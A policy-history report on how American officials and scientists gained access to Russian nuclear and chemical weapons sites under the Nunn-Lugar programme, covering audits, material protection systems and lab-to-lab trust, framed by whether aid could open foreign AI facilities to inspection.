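# American access to Russian weapons facilities under Cooperative Threat Reduction, and whether aid could open AI facilities

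## What Nunn-Lugar was and which Russian sites were at stake

Cooperative Threat Reduction, better known as Nunn-Lugar after the two American senators who proposed it, is a set of programmes that the United States began in 1991 to help the former Soviet states secure and destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Strictly, the name refers only to the Defense Department's work, but looser use also includes the Energy Department's work on nuclear material. For about two decades, the United States paid for fences, cameras, the scrapping of missiles and submarines, and a plant to destroy chemical weapons, and American staff went to Russian sites that had been closed to all foreigners.

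Accounts differ on why Russia let Americans into those sites. Some credit a donor's right to inspect what it had paid for, while others credit trust between weapons scientists or the weakness of the Russian state. The question also matters for AI, because a government that wants to see inside another country's AI facilities could try offering help in exchange for access.

### The weapons complex in late 1991

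*With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), the Defense Department's official history of the programme, puts the Soviet arsenal at about 27,000 nuclear weapons, with delivery systems that included 1,398 intercontinental missiles and 162 long-range bombers. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, four new states had some of these weapons on their soil. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus nominally became the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers in the world. The 43rd Rocket Army alone had 35,000 men and more than 1,300 warheads across Ukraine and Belarus. The last warheads outside Russia were returned there by the end of 1996, according to Michael Jasinski of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and Russia was then responsible for the security of all the warheads.

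The raw material for new weapons, plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), was a messier problem. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how Russia and its neighbours kept theirs. Its report, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), put Soviet production at up to 1,200 tonnes of HEU and 200 tonnes of plutonium. About half of Russia's stock was inside weapons. The rest, according to the National Academies' *Importance of Modern MPC&A Systems in Russia*, was metal, oxide, solution and scrap at plants and institutes across the country. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that 25 kilograms of HEU or 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for one bomb, so the 600 tonnes of HEU outside weapons would be enough for about 24,000. American officials knew of 80 to 100 facilities that handled such material and thought there might be 35 more.

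The Soviet state had protected all this mainly by controlling and watching people. It put the weapons plants in closed cities, fenced towns that outsiders could enter only with permission, and the KGB watched the staff. Nobody handled material without at least two colleagues present, one of them from the security services. The state relied less on records, which plants kept on paper, chiefly to show that they had met production quotas. Some managers reportedly kept material off the books to make up for any month when production fell short.

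Without the police state and regular wages, little of this system remained. An official at one large weapons facility told GAO that workers had gone months without pay and that someone had stolen platinum and gold, though no nuclear material. At the Kurchatov Institute, a research centre in Moscow, the auditors found a crumbling concrete fence with no visible cameras or sensors. Accompanied by an institute official, they then walked into a site holding several hundred kilograms of weapons-usable material without showing identification. The one guard in the building had no gun. Conditions worsened before they improved. After the rouble collapsed in 1998, the National Academies heard of guards leaving their posts to look for food.

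It is hard to say how much material went missing. Police seized 2.72 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in Prague in December 1994, and there were a handful of other cases in Russia and Germany. GAO found no direct evidence of a black market linking thieves to buyers. But the authorities had caught these smugglers by chance rather than through alarms or inventory checks, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that little was stolen.

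### The kinds of site and who ran them

| Kind of site | Examples | Russian body in charge | US department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile, bomber and submarine bases | Rocket army bases, naval ports | Ministry of Defence | Defense |
| Warhead storage sites | National depots, navy stores | Ministry of Defence | Defense, with Energy at some navy sites |
| Weapons laboratories | Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16), Snezhinsk (formerly Chelyabinsk-70) | Minatom | Energy |
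| Serial production plants, which assemble and dismantle warheads | Avangard, Lesnoy, Zarechny, Trekhgorny | Minatom | Energy |
| Uranium and plutonium plants | Mayak at Ozersk, Seversk, Zheleznogorsk | Minatom | Energy |
| Naval fuel stores | Refuelling ships, shipyards, the icebreaker fleet | Navy and others | Energy |
| Civilian institutes and fuel plants | Kurchatov, Obninsk, Elektrostal | Minatom and others | Energy |
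| Chemical weapons sites | Shchuch'ye | Ministry of Defence at first | Defense |

Minatom, the Ministry of Atomic Energy, ran the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants and much of the civilian nuclear industry. The Federal Security Service (FSB), which took over the KGB's domestic work, protected state secrets and vetted foreign visitors. Interior Ministry troops guarded the gates. Russia also had a nuclear regulator, Gosatomnadzor, but GAO found that it had no basis in law and often disagreed with Minatom over their oversight roles. An American who wanted to visit a plant therefore had to deal with several agencies, and the plant's director might not have the authority to approve the visit.

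The Energy Department's list of sites where it was cooperating in January 1998, which the National Academies reprint, has 40 entries, half of them defence sites and half civilian. It includes all four serial production plants, but being listed meant only that some kind of cooperation was under way.

### The 1991 Act and its first $400 million

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar attached their proposal to a bill on a treaty limiting tanks and artillery in Europe. The Senate passed the proposal by 86 votes to 8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. The bill became law as the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

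Nunn-Lugar let the president move up to $400 million from the Defense Department's existing budget, but not from training, depot maintenance or anything else the armed forces needed to stay ready. The money was to help destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons, to transport, store and safeguard them until they were destroyed, and to set up safeguards against their spread.

Before any aid could flow, the president had to certify that the recipient was "committed to" six things:

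- spending substantial resources of its own on dismantling the weapons;
- forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons it destroyed;
- keeping material from dismantled warheads out of new ones;
- facilitating American verification of the destruction that the programme supported;
- complying with arms control agreements;
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities.

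The wording required only a commitment, not performance, which left presidents considerable discretion. Still, the fourth condition tied the aid to US verification from the start.

Opponents in Congress called the program foreign aid. They also worried that Moscow would let the United States pay for scrapping old missiles and spend the savings on new ones. Supporters answered that the country would be, in Senator Biden's phrase, "assisting ourselves". Partly to meet such doubts, the United States provided most of the aid in forms other than cash. The Act called for using American technology and technicians as far as feasible, and in 1997 GAO described most of the Defense Department's assistance as goods and services: equipment, logistics, materials and training. Someone had to deliver the equipment, install it and check on it later, so this form of aid raised the question of who would be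 allowed into which sites.

The program started slowly. GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (July 1992) reported that money was not the constraint, since officials had not yet assigned most of the $400 million to specific projects. Washington first had to negotiate an umbrella agreement with each recipient, covering liability, taxes, customs and, in Russia's case, a right to check how the aid was used.

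### How two departments came to share the work

The Act made the Defense Department the executive agent, which called in experts from the Energy and State Departments as needed. The Defense Department kept responsibility for missiles, silos, bombers and submarines, the transport and storage of warheads, and chemical weapons. The Energy Department took responsibility for nuclear material outside weapons, because its laboratory staff design American warheads and know how to look after plutonium.

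For a few years the Energy Department's work ran on two tracks. Under the government-to-government programme, which ministries agreed to in 1993, the Defense Department paid for the work and the Energy Department supplied the staff. Under the lab-to-lab programme, which began in April 1994, American laboratories signed contracts directly with Russian ones. In September 1995 President Clinton told the Energy Department to plan for upgrades at every known facility by 2002, and he moved funding and management to the department in fiscal year 1996. A single task force ran both tracks from 1997. The combined budget for nuclear material security rose from $3 million in 1993 to $132 million in 1998.

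The departments' responsibilities overlapped somewhat. The Energy Department worked at some navy warhead sites, and the Defense Department paid for a large storage facility at Mayak for material from dismantled warheads. The State Department funded research grants for weapons scientists, so that they would not sell their skills abroad, and helped with export controls.

In a foreword to Harahan's history, Nunn and Lugar credit the programme with deactivating more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroying more than 2,500 missiles, 33 submarines and 155 bombers. Those totals cover all the former Soviet states. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), the work in Russia was unfinished when the United States and Russia sharply cut their cooperation after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014. The dates below also draw on the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative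 Threat Reduction* and on a paper for the Stanley Foundation.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 1991 | The Nunn-Lugar Act becomes law; the Soviet Union dissolves | U.S. Congress |
| 1992 | The United States and Russia sign the umbrella agreement | |
| April 1994 | The lab-to-lab programme begins | GAO |
| January 1995 | Minatom agrees to admit Americans to five facilities with weapons-usable material | GAO |
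| Fiscal year 1996 | The Energy Department takes over all work on nuclear material | GAO |
| End of 1996 | The last warheads outside Russia return there | Jasinski |
| 1998 | The rouble collapses; guards and staff go unpaid | National Academies |
| After September 2001 | Russian generals ask for help in moving and storing warheads | Harahan |
| February 2005 | Presidents Bush and Putin agree at Bratislava to speed up security work | Congressional Research Service |
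| June 2013 | The agreement behind the Defense Department's work expires | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2014 | Most of the remaining joint nuclear security projects end | Stanley Foundation |

### What a material protection system is

Most of the arguments about entry concern material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A), which means keeping people from stealing nuclear material and detecting any theft.

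One of the first buildings to get such a system was a reactor building at the Kurchatov Institute that held about 80 kilograms of weapons-usable material. Its "zero-power" reactor uses fuel that never becomes very radioactive. This makes experiments easier, but it also means thieves could carry the fuel away without much danger to themselves.

Protection is the outermost layer. The laboratories put up a new fence with sensors, television cameras and better lighting, and connected them to an alarm display. The fence slows a determined intruder while the sensors raise the alarm, and guards must arrive before he gets through. Hungry guards were therefore a concern in 1998, because they might not respond to an alarm.

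Control covers what happens inside. At the entrance the teams installed a portal monitor, which detects radiation from nuclear material as a person walks through, and a metal detector, which can catch the shielding a thief might wrap around the material. They also restricted entry to the rooms where the material was kept. Seals are part of control too, since they should show whether anyone has opened a container, though they can't prevent it. Many Russian facilities used wire and wax seals, which an insider could remove and replace without leaving a trace. American facilities used numbered copper seals that staff crimped shut. In 1996 the work moved on to Kurchatov's central store. The plans there included bar codes and a programme of tamper-indicating devices, according to the project summary *US/Russian laboratory-to-laboratory program in materials protection, control and accounting*.

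Accounting is the part that outsiders tend to forget. Staff count and measure everything in the building and compare the result with the books:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is rarely zero, because measurements have errors and material sticks in pipes, so it takes skill to tell an innocent difference from a theft. Soviet plants often did not measure such losses and wrote off a standard allowance, so repeated small thefts would go unnoticed if they stayed within it. In 1992 an employee of the Luch research association took 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 20 to 25 separate thefts, or roughly 60 to 75 grams at a time. Even counting items could be a large job. At the physics institute in Obninsk, one reactor had between 70,000 and 80,000 small fuel discs containing uranium and plutonium, and when GAO visited in 1995 nobody there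 had an exact number.

In 2001 GAO described the new systems as less stringent than those in the United States and meant to stop a single employee or a small group of criminals.

### A ladder of access

"The Americans got in" can mean very different things. It helps to separate five rungs:

1. The city: a visitor may pass the fence around a closed town.
2. The site: the visitor may enter the grounds of the plant or institute.
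3. The building: the visitor may enter the building that holds the weapons, the material or the funded work.
4. The object: the visitor may see, and perhaps measure, the warhead, component or container itself.
5. The data: the visitor may learn its secret particulars, such as its mass, composition or design.

It is fair to speak of access only from the third rung upwards. In March 1995 the weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 showed American visitors a model system for material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A), with cameras, seals and computerised accounts. The visitors had reached a closed city that no foreigner could have entered a decade earlier, but the demonstration did nothing directly to protect the laboratory's own stocks. At the Elektrostal fuel plant, Minatom at first agreed to cooperate only on a production line for low-enriched uranium, which is no use for a bomb. This gave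 the Americans access to the building but not to the highly enriched uranium, which they cared about most. The new equipment still protected that uranium, because its production line was in the same building.

Official figures often count sites, which can overstate progress. By the late 1990s the Energy Department believed it had work under way at almost every site with weapons-usable material. But the National Academies found that very few of these sites had work under way in every building where material was stored, and that at many sites the Americans knew only in very general terms what some buildings contained. More than 400 buildings needed better systems. In 2007 GAO reported that Russia still would not let the Energy Department enter two sites with many buildings and vast amounts of material.

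The higher levels of access are also harder to rank than the lower ones, because people who never enter a building can receive photographs and operating records from it, while someone standing next to a sealed container may learn nothing about what is inside.

### Entering as a donor and entering under a treaty

Americans also visited Russian bases in the 1990s as arms control inspectors, and people easily confuse the two kinds of visit. Under START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range missiles and bombers, inspectors from each country visited the other's bases to check declared missiles and launchers against agreed numbers. A state that refused them entry was in breach of the treaty.

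American representatives visited Russian sites under aid agreements to check what the United States had paid for, such as whether a fence was standing or whether computers were in the accounting office and had not been put up for sale. The aid gave Russians no reason to inspect American sites in return. If Russia refused a visit, the United States could do little more than complain or withhold the next shipment. Oversight was even looser in the lab-to-lab programme, which fell outside the formal agreements on audits. The American laboratories protected themselves by paying only after the Russian side had delivered a defined piece of work.

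In 1991 Congress listed verification of the funded destruction and compliance with arms control agreements as separate conditions for the aid. The two could overlap at a missile silo, where the Defense Department paid for the demolition and START inspectors confirmed it. They did not overlap at the serial production plants or the plutonium stores. START limited missiles, bombers and the warheads that counted against them. No treaty gave foreigners a right to enter the plants where Russia took its warheads apart, so Americans could go there only as donors, customers or guests.

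## The argument that aid should carry a right to inspect

On one account, Americans got into Russian weapons sites by paying for access. Congress, GAO and the Defense Department all wanted proof of where the money went, and their case was strong. The United States was sending equipment into the weapons complex of a country that had been its main enemy until 1991, and much of it had more than one use. For example, a crane that lifts an old missile out of a silo can also lower a new one in. Russia also needed the help, so the United States could make checks a condition of giving it.

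Congress pressed for more oversight of the aid over time. In 1992 it wanted 15 days' notice before the Defense Department committed money to a project, but it let the administration choose the projects. By 1994 GAO was reporting that nobody had audited any of the aid. Some members worried that the money was paying for American delegations' air tickets and hotel rooms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. In the defence authorisation act for 1995, Congress ordered the department to report on whether recipients were using the aid as intended.

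The umbrella agreement of June 1992 suggests that the United States had real leverage. Under the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), where SSD stands for "safe, secure dismantlement", Russia waived taxes and customs duties on the aid and gave up inspecting it at the border. It agreed not to sue over injuries to its personnel or damage to its property, and it gave visiting American officials the immunities of an embassy's technical staff. The United States promised no particular sum in return, because the aid depended on Congress appropriating the money. When other countries later prepared to fund similar work, the Arms Control Association's *The Next Steps in U.S. Nonproliferation Policy* predicted that it would be hard to get Russia to grant them the audit rights and exemptions it had given the United States, but expressed optimism that the prospect of new money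 would help.

### What the 1992 agreement allowed

The American negotiators got much less on entry to Russian sites. The agreement gave US representatives the right to examine the use of anything the United States had supplied, "if possible at sites of their location or use". The two governments still had to agree on procedures, and each project needed an implementing agreement with its own terms. An early one, from July 1992, covered the destruction of chemical weapons. *Letter Dated 3 August 1992 from the Representative of the United States* (Ledogar, 1992) conveyed its text to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva.

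| | Umbrella agreement, June 1992 | Chemical weapons agreement, July 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| What Americans could examine | The use of any material, training or services they had supplied | The same |
| Where | At the site of use, "if possible" | The same, plus any place where Defense Department contractors were working |
| Notice | "Upon request" | 30 days |
| How often | No stated limit | Three times a calendar year |
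| Records | All related records, until three years after the agreement ended | The same |

The 30 days' notice and the limit of three visits a year became standard for projects in Russia and narrowed the general right. The text also added a right to visit contractors at work, with no notice period or annual limit. These visits proved more useful than the formal examinations.

The agreement covered only American aid. If the United States supplied a container for a warhead, its inspectors could ask to see the container, but they had no right to see the warhead, the Russian equipment beside it or the building next door. Russia promised to help Americans enter and leave the country, but did not promise to let them into a plant. The agreement included the words "if possible" without saying who would decide what was possible.

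The promises also lasted for different lengths of time. Russia's promise not to pass the aid to anyone else or use it for other purposes had no time limit, and would hold even if the agreement ended. The American right to inspect the records would lapse after three years. Either government could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

### Proof of use and knowledge of weapons

A right to inspect could give a donor proof that nobody has diverted the aid, and it could also give knowledge of the weapons programme itself, such as how many warheads there are and where they are. The umbrella agreement covered only the first.

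Russian officials wanted to be sure that the audits were not arms control inspections before they let any auditors in. The Defense Department planned its first audit in Russia for July 1994, but Russia questioned the procedures and the audit was delayed. The suspicion is understandable, because the department had given the job to its On-Site Inspection Agency, which also inspected Soviet and Russian bases under arms control treaties. In March 1995 American officials met the Russians and assured them that the audits were different from arms control verification, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). The first audit took place that May.

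Some in Congress also wanted information about the weapons themselves. From late 1999 the law required the department's annual report on the aid to include specific information about Russia's tactical nuclear warheads, the shorter-range weapons that START did not cover. Teams checking donated equipment such as cranes and computers could not have supplied this. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2000) noted that the next report to reach Congress left the information out, and the department eventually sent it in a separate document. By 2003 the Bush administration had made greater transparency one of the programme's four objectives. The Congressional Research Service describes this as something of a departure, because earlier administrations had raised openness with Russia in private and had not tied it directly to the programme's goals.

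American visitors no doubt learned things about Russian sites while checking on equipment. But the agreement gave them no right to that information, and Russia could refuse requests for it without violating the terms.

### How the audits worked and what they found

For a typical "audit and examination", as the department called it, officials chose a project based on the value of the equipment, the risk of losing it and the date of the last visit. They gave 30 days' notice and waited for the host government to approve the visit. The team then met the people who used the equipment, counted the expensive items and compared the results with its lists. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001) describes a visit to a business centre in Reutov, near Moscow, where the team checked about $270,000 worth of office equipment. The teams did not assess whether a project was working well or worth the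 money.

The first audit in Russia covered 115 kits for making railcars safer for carrying nuclear weapons and material. The inspectors saw eight converted railcars and 32 uninstalled kits, and reviewed documents for all 115.

The number of audits rose quickly and then fell. The department had completed 28 in the four recipient countries by the end of 1996. It completed 17 in 1998 and 22 in 1999, including eight in Russia each year. In 2000 it completed only 14 of the 23 it had planned, mostly because of a dispute with Russia about the procedures. Seven of the 13 audits planned for Russia that year did not take place.

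The audits found very little misuse. In 1995 the department said it was reasonably confident that recipients were using the aid as intended, with one exception, whose details are classified. For 1996 it reported that American intelligence had detected no diversions, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (1997).

These findings are more reliable for some years than for others. The 1995 statement was based on information about nine of the 23 projects then using American aid, and the department had audited only three of them. GAO also doubted that the audits could show that recipients were using the aid only for its agreed purpose, as the implementing agreements required. Under the audit plan for armoured blankets, which protect warheads in transit, inspectors were to look for worn spots, folds and rips. Such wear indicates that a blanket has been used, but not for what purpose.

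The department's bookkeeping was also poor. It sent Congress its report for 1997 16 months late, and stated there that it had accounted for about $200 million of the $298 million worth of equipment delivered. When GAO asked, officials could not say where the figures came from. The lists gave the place where the department had handed equipment over, which was not always where the equipment ended up.

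The evidence was better by 2001, when GAO concluded that the department could reasonably account for at least 95 per cent of the aid by value, using audits, visits by project managers and intelligence. That makes large-scale diversion unlikely. But most of the rest was equipment at sites where Russia restricted or refused entry. These included some of the most important sites, such as the warhead stores, for which the auditors had to accept photographs.

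### Paying only for accepted work

The audits became less important as the aid shifted from equipment to services. Equipment made up 45 per cent of the aid in 1994 but less than 1 per cent in 2000. By then the United States was mainly paying for work such as cutting up submarines or building a storage facility for plutonium and uranium.

The umbrella agreement let each government award contracts under its own law, so the Defense Department used American procurement rules. Contractors in the recipient countries worked for a fixed price, and the department paid for each stage of the work only after a US government representative had accepted it. The Americans had good reason not to pay for work they could not see, so entry to the sites became part of the bargain.

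Project managers and maintenance crews got access far more often than auditors did. Managers made 70 visits between October 2000 and February 2001. In the year to April 2001, the contractor that maintained the equipment scheduled 361 visits across the recipient countries. Only nine were refused, all at Russian sites for dismantling missiles and other strategic arms.

From 1999, Russia denied audit teams access to the sites where it was destroying missiles and bombers and to the project for storing nuclear material. The Defense Department considered this a breach of the agreements, though its project managers could usually enter the same sites. A likely reason is that the managers' visits led to payments and repairs, whereas an audit brought the Russians no benefit and might lead to a complaint.

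Officials told GAO that they could account for the aid without the cancelled audits. At one site in Ukraine, a project manager saw 16 of 33 American dump trucks in October 2000, and an audit team saw 17 there in December. The officials still wanted to keep the audits to avoid giving up a right they had negotiated. GAO recommended sending the teams to the projects the department knew least about and having them assess whether the work was effective.

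The rule about accepting work had limits at the most sensitive sites, where the United States sometimes settled for less proof instead of withholding the money. Where a government restricted or refused entry, the department often hired local contractors directly. In Ukraine, it gave the defence ministry a $10.3 million cash grant to help remove the last warheads and eliminate missiles. The department explained that Ukraine's agreement with Russia did not allow foreigners to watch this work. American auditors reviewed the ministry's financial statements instead, and Ukraine later agreed to put about $5 million of the grant into a contract that the department could audit.

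### Certification and waivers

The six conditions that the president had to certify under the 1991 Act gave Congress broader leverage. President Clinton certified Russia for several years despite doubts that it was complying with agreements on chemical and biological weapons, because President Yeltsin had promised verbally to resolve them. In April 2002 the Bush administration looked at the same information and refused to certify Russia.

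The refusal prevented the Defense Department from signing new contracts, and many projects stalled. The administration did not want to end the programme, so it asked Congress for the power to waive the conditions. Congress granted that power for three years, then removed the time limit in the defence authorisation act for 2006. The 110th Congress (2007–2008) removed the conditions themselves. Congress had also set separate conditions for the chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye.

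The Bush administration defended the combination of conditions and waivers as a way to encourage openness that let it hold Russia to a high standard in public and still keep the work going. Some members of Congress agreed. Others thought securing weapons was too urgent to depend on how Russia behaved elsewhere. Others wanted tighter limits on waivers because they saw Russia's nuclear cooperation with Iran and its military modernisation as the greater dangers.

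The main weakness of the leverage argument is that the United States wanted the work done as much as Russia did. If the United States refused to pay for securing a warhead, the warhead would be less secure. Opponents of adding more conditions warned that Russia might give up the aid and keep its weapons. The United States paid for trains that carried Russian warheads to storage and dismantlement sites, and wanted more information about the shipments. The shipments stopped from November 2004 to May 2005 while the two governments resolved the matter, and the number of trains fell from 45 in 2004 to 24 in 2005.

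### The charge that the programme did little

Some American critics thought no inspection right could justify the aid. In the mid-1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, called on Congress to stop funding the programme. It argued that the programme had done "relatively little" to destroy weapons and had eased the Russian military's budget problems, freeing money for the war in Chechnya and for modernisation.

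The first charge was fair at the time, because after three years the government had spent only about a tenth of the $1.2 billion that Congress had provided, and its authority to spend $329 million had lapsed. Some of the projects were also doubtful. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) suggested that Congress consider withholding large sums for defence conversion, or helping arms factories switch to civilian products, in Russia. Three years later GAO could not confirm that the conversion projects it reviewed had directly reduced anyone's military capability. Congress barred the programme from funding conversion, housing for retired officers and environmental clean-up.

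Later events weakened the charge. Spending reached nearly $2.9 billion by mid-2003, and the programme went on to deactivate thousands of warheads. In 2006 the Cato Institute itself published a study in which Rensselaer Lee, a specialist on nuclear smuggling, treated Russia's poorly secured nuclear stocks as a major danger and found existing efforts insufficient.

### The charge that aid paid for new Russian weapons

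The second charge, which opponents had already raised in 1991, is harder to dismiss. Even when all the equipment goes where it should, aid can free money for other uses if the recipient would otherwise have paid for the work.

In its original form, though, the charge is hard to reconcile with the first. The programme had spent roughly $120 million in four countries by late 1994, which could not have freed much money for a war. Spending later grew to about $1.7 billion on projects in Russia by May 2003.

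Russia would probably have paid for some of the projects itself but not others. START obliged it to destroy missiles and launchers, so it might have found the money for some of that work. But the recipient governments told the United States that they could no longer afford the work and were falling behind schedule. Governments that want aid have reason to plead poverty, but the claim was believable in Russia's case because it was failing to pay workers at its own weapons plants. Aid for fences and alarms around nuclear material was the least likely to replace Russian spending, because a government that short of money would probably have put off installing them.

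Defenders mostly answered that the United States got good value for its money. William Perry, Clinton's defence secretary, called the programme "defense by other means", because it eliminated weapons for far less than the United States had spent on deterring their use. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* put the cost at under $3 billion over seven years, less than one year of American research on missile defence. Lugar (1999) cited the administration's plan to raise funding by some 65 per cent as a sign of the programme's value, although a bigger budget is better evidence of political support than of results. These are good arguments that the programme was a bargain, but they don't rule out that Russia spent some of the savings on new weapons.

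Auditors could confirm that every crane was in its proper place, but they could not tell from this what Russia had done with the money it saved. They would have needed to see Russia's defence budget and know what it would have contained without the aid. The umbrella agreement gave them no right to see the budget. Congress also never defined the "legitimate defense requirements" that the 1991 Act set as the limit on military modernisation.

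The United States, the European Union and other countries funded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which gave weapons scientists grants for peaceful research. European Union auditors examining the center's accounts tried to find out whether the scientists' institutes were also getting money from elsewhere for the costs they charged to the center. GAO reported that the auditors could not tell because the institutes restricted access to their records.

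## The argument that trust between scientists opened the sites

Under their right to inspect, American auditors saw railcars, cranes and offices, but not the plutonium and HEU in Minatom's laboratories. American weapons scientists got closer to that material. According to a second account, this was because Russian weapons scientists had come to trust them.

The best-known advocate of this account is Siegfried Hecker, who from 1986 to 1997 directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first American atomic bomb. In *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round-table discussion among the laboratory's staff published in Los Alamos Science, he credited much of the success to "trust and personal friendship". Caitlin Talmadge made the case from outside the laboratories in *Striking a Balance* (2005). She compared work negotiated by diplomats with work that scientists arranged among themselves,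 and found that the scientists reached more important sites, sooner and for less money. But she did not think trust was enough, because governments still had to set the goals, find the money and protect the scientists from other officials.

### Contacts before the Soviet collapse

Weapons physicists in the two countries had been reading each other's published papers since the late 1950s. Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii of Arzamas-16 both used explosives to compress magnetic fields to very high strengths. Fowler had known of Pavlovskii's work since 1965, but the Soviet authorities kept Pavlovskii away from conferences that year and in 1979. The two men first met in Novosibirsk in 1982. Los Alamos meanwhile spent almost $300,000 on copying one of Pavlovskii's generators. When Pavlovskii heard a talk about the copy in 1983, he asked such awkward questions that Fowler interrupted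 to admit that Los Alamos had copied his generator. They became friends, though Fowler recalled that each was also trying to get information out of the other.

A larger group met through the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988. A treaty from the 1970s limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but each government suspected the other of cheating. The Americans wanted to measure explosions by running a cable down a hole near the bomb and timing the shock wave as it travelled along the cable. Teams from both countries measured one American test in Nevada and one Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, and their results agreed. The teams later designed devices together to stop the cables from picking up secret information about the bomb.

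Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, became head of Minatom four years later. He told an American colleague that he had once sat on a committee that picked American cities as targets, and that the job would be harder now that he could picture people living there.

The Soviet scientists made most of the early offers. Pavlovskii proposed a joint programme in a letter to Fowler in 1989. Chelyabinsk-70 invited a few Americans for two days in August 1990 and gave them a list of 13 possible topics. That October Mikhailov took an American treaty delegation to Arzamas-16, after two discussions with Gorbachev's deputy. Los Alamos sent Washington a plan for exchanges in December 1990 and heard nothing for about nine months. Hecker conceded that the Americans had taken a long time to stop treating such contacts mainly as a chance to gather intelligence.

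These visits are good evidence for Hecker's account, because Americans entered both closed cities more than a year before Congress offered any aid. But the two governments had helped build this trust. They had negotiated the test measurements, and Mikhailov met the Americans as a member of an official delegation.

### From the directors' visits to a standing contract

In December 1991 the energy secretary, James Watkins, asked the directors of his laboratories how to keep Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad. Hecker suggested asking the directors of the Soviet laboratories. In February 1992 the directors of Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 visited the United States, and Hecker and John Nuckolls, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, then went to Russia.

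At Chelyabinsk-70 the two groups drew up a list of joint projects ranging from basic physics to the control of nuclear material. Watkins approved only the physics, because other departments had to agree to anything more sensitive. The Russians had limits too. When Hecker asked his hosts how they would find out within a couple of hours whether any of their plutonium was missing, he got what he called "stony silence".

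Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 signed their first physics contracts in October 1992. Los Alamos paid $100,000 for a test of a large Russian generator and another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's generators, which the Russians would bring to New Mexico. The money came from Los Alamos's own research budget. Los Alamos paid only on delivery and did not track how the Russian laboratory spent the money. A donor's auditors would have objected to this arrangement, but it gave the Russians no reason to fear that the Americans wanted to inspect them.

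The joint physics work did get Americans into buildings. In August 1993 Steve Younger, who led the Los Alamos side of the work, went to Arzamas-16 to find out why the first experiment was late. His hosts showed his team the generator in one of the laboratory's most closely guarded areas, behind many fences. Russian technicians surrounded the visitors and bumped into anyone who strayed. The joint test took place a month later. In October a Russian team ran experiments at Los Alamos, the first joint Russian-American experiments inside that laboratory's fence.

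In January 1994 Hecker and Vladimir Belugin, the director of Arzamas-16, signed an umbrella contract for up to $2 million of joint work. The contract settled the legal terms in advance, so a new project might need only a two-page order. At the same meeting their staff outlined a plan for protecting nuclear material, although the Energy Department had not yet given them permission to do that work.

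### Diplomacy and the production line at Elektrostal

The two governments had been discussing the protection of nuclear material since early 1992. The United States had set aside about $10 million for it, or 2.5 per cent of the first $400 million of Nunn-Lugar money. A senior American official quoted by the researcher Oleg Bukharin complained that the two sides managed only one significant exchange every few months, because American diplomats spoke from notes that several departments had to clear. Any change to the American position looked like a concession. Russian officials suspected American motives, would not admit to having a problem and had not settled which of them was in charge.

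In September 1993, after nearly two years, the Defense Department and Minatom signed an agreement. The first project was a model upgrade at Elektrostal, a fuel plant near Moscow. It covered the line for low-enriched uranium, which a terrorist had almost no reason to steal. The plant also had thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU), but Russian negotiators repeatedly refused to include weapons-usable material. Talmadge writes that the part of the plant with the HEU got no upgrade of its own, despite further talks in late 1993 and 1994.

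Other evidence suggests the diplomats achieved more than this. *US-Russian collaboration for enhancing nuclear materials protection, control, and accounting* (1996), a paper by the American laboratories working at Elektrostal, dates the choice of the production line to February 1994 and the start of work to June. It lists early success there as one reason Russia then proposed five more places for joint work, including the plant's line for more highly enriched fuel and the plutonium complex at Mayak.

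Matthew Bunn, who was a White House adviser in 1994, gives reciprocity as another reason in *Cooperation to Secure Nuclear Stockpiles* (2006). Early that year, American officials asked Russia to name its five to ten most vulnerable facilities so the United States could pay to fix them first. The Russians refused because they understood this as a request to show possible spies their worst sites while American companies took the money. The Americans then proposed that Russian experts see how the United States guarded plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, and that Americans see an equivalent store at Mayak. Russia accepted. Mayak's security chief told the visitors that he had orders to show them exactly as much as the Russians had seen at Hanford.

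In January 1995 Minatom agreed to admit Americans to five facilities with weapons-usable material. The governments made progress, though slowly, and at Mayak they relied on an even exchange rather than friendship.

### Six contracts at Arzamas-16

By the spring of 1994, Congress was alarmed by reports of nuclear theft in Russia and annoyed that so little was being done about it. In April, Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy, met with Hecker for the first time, having just faced hostile questions about the problem. Hecker proposed adding nuclear material security to the laboratories' joint work. Curtis agreed at once and found $2 million for it.

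Younger telephoned Radi Il'kaev, a senior scientist at Arzamas-16, and asked whether such a programme was possible. Il'kaev had to consult Moscow, but he had an answer after a weekend of calls. About six weeks after the meeting with Curtis, Hecker was in Arzamas-16 to sign the contracts.

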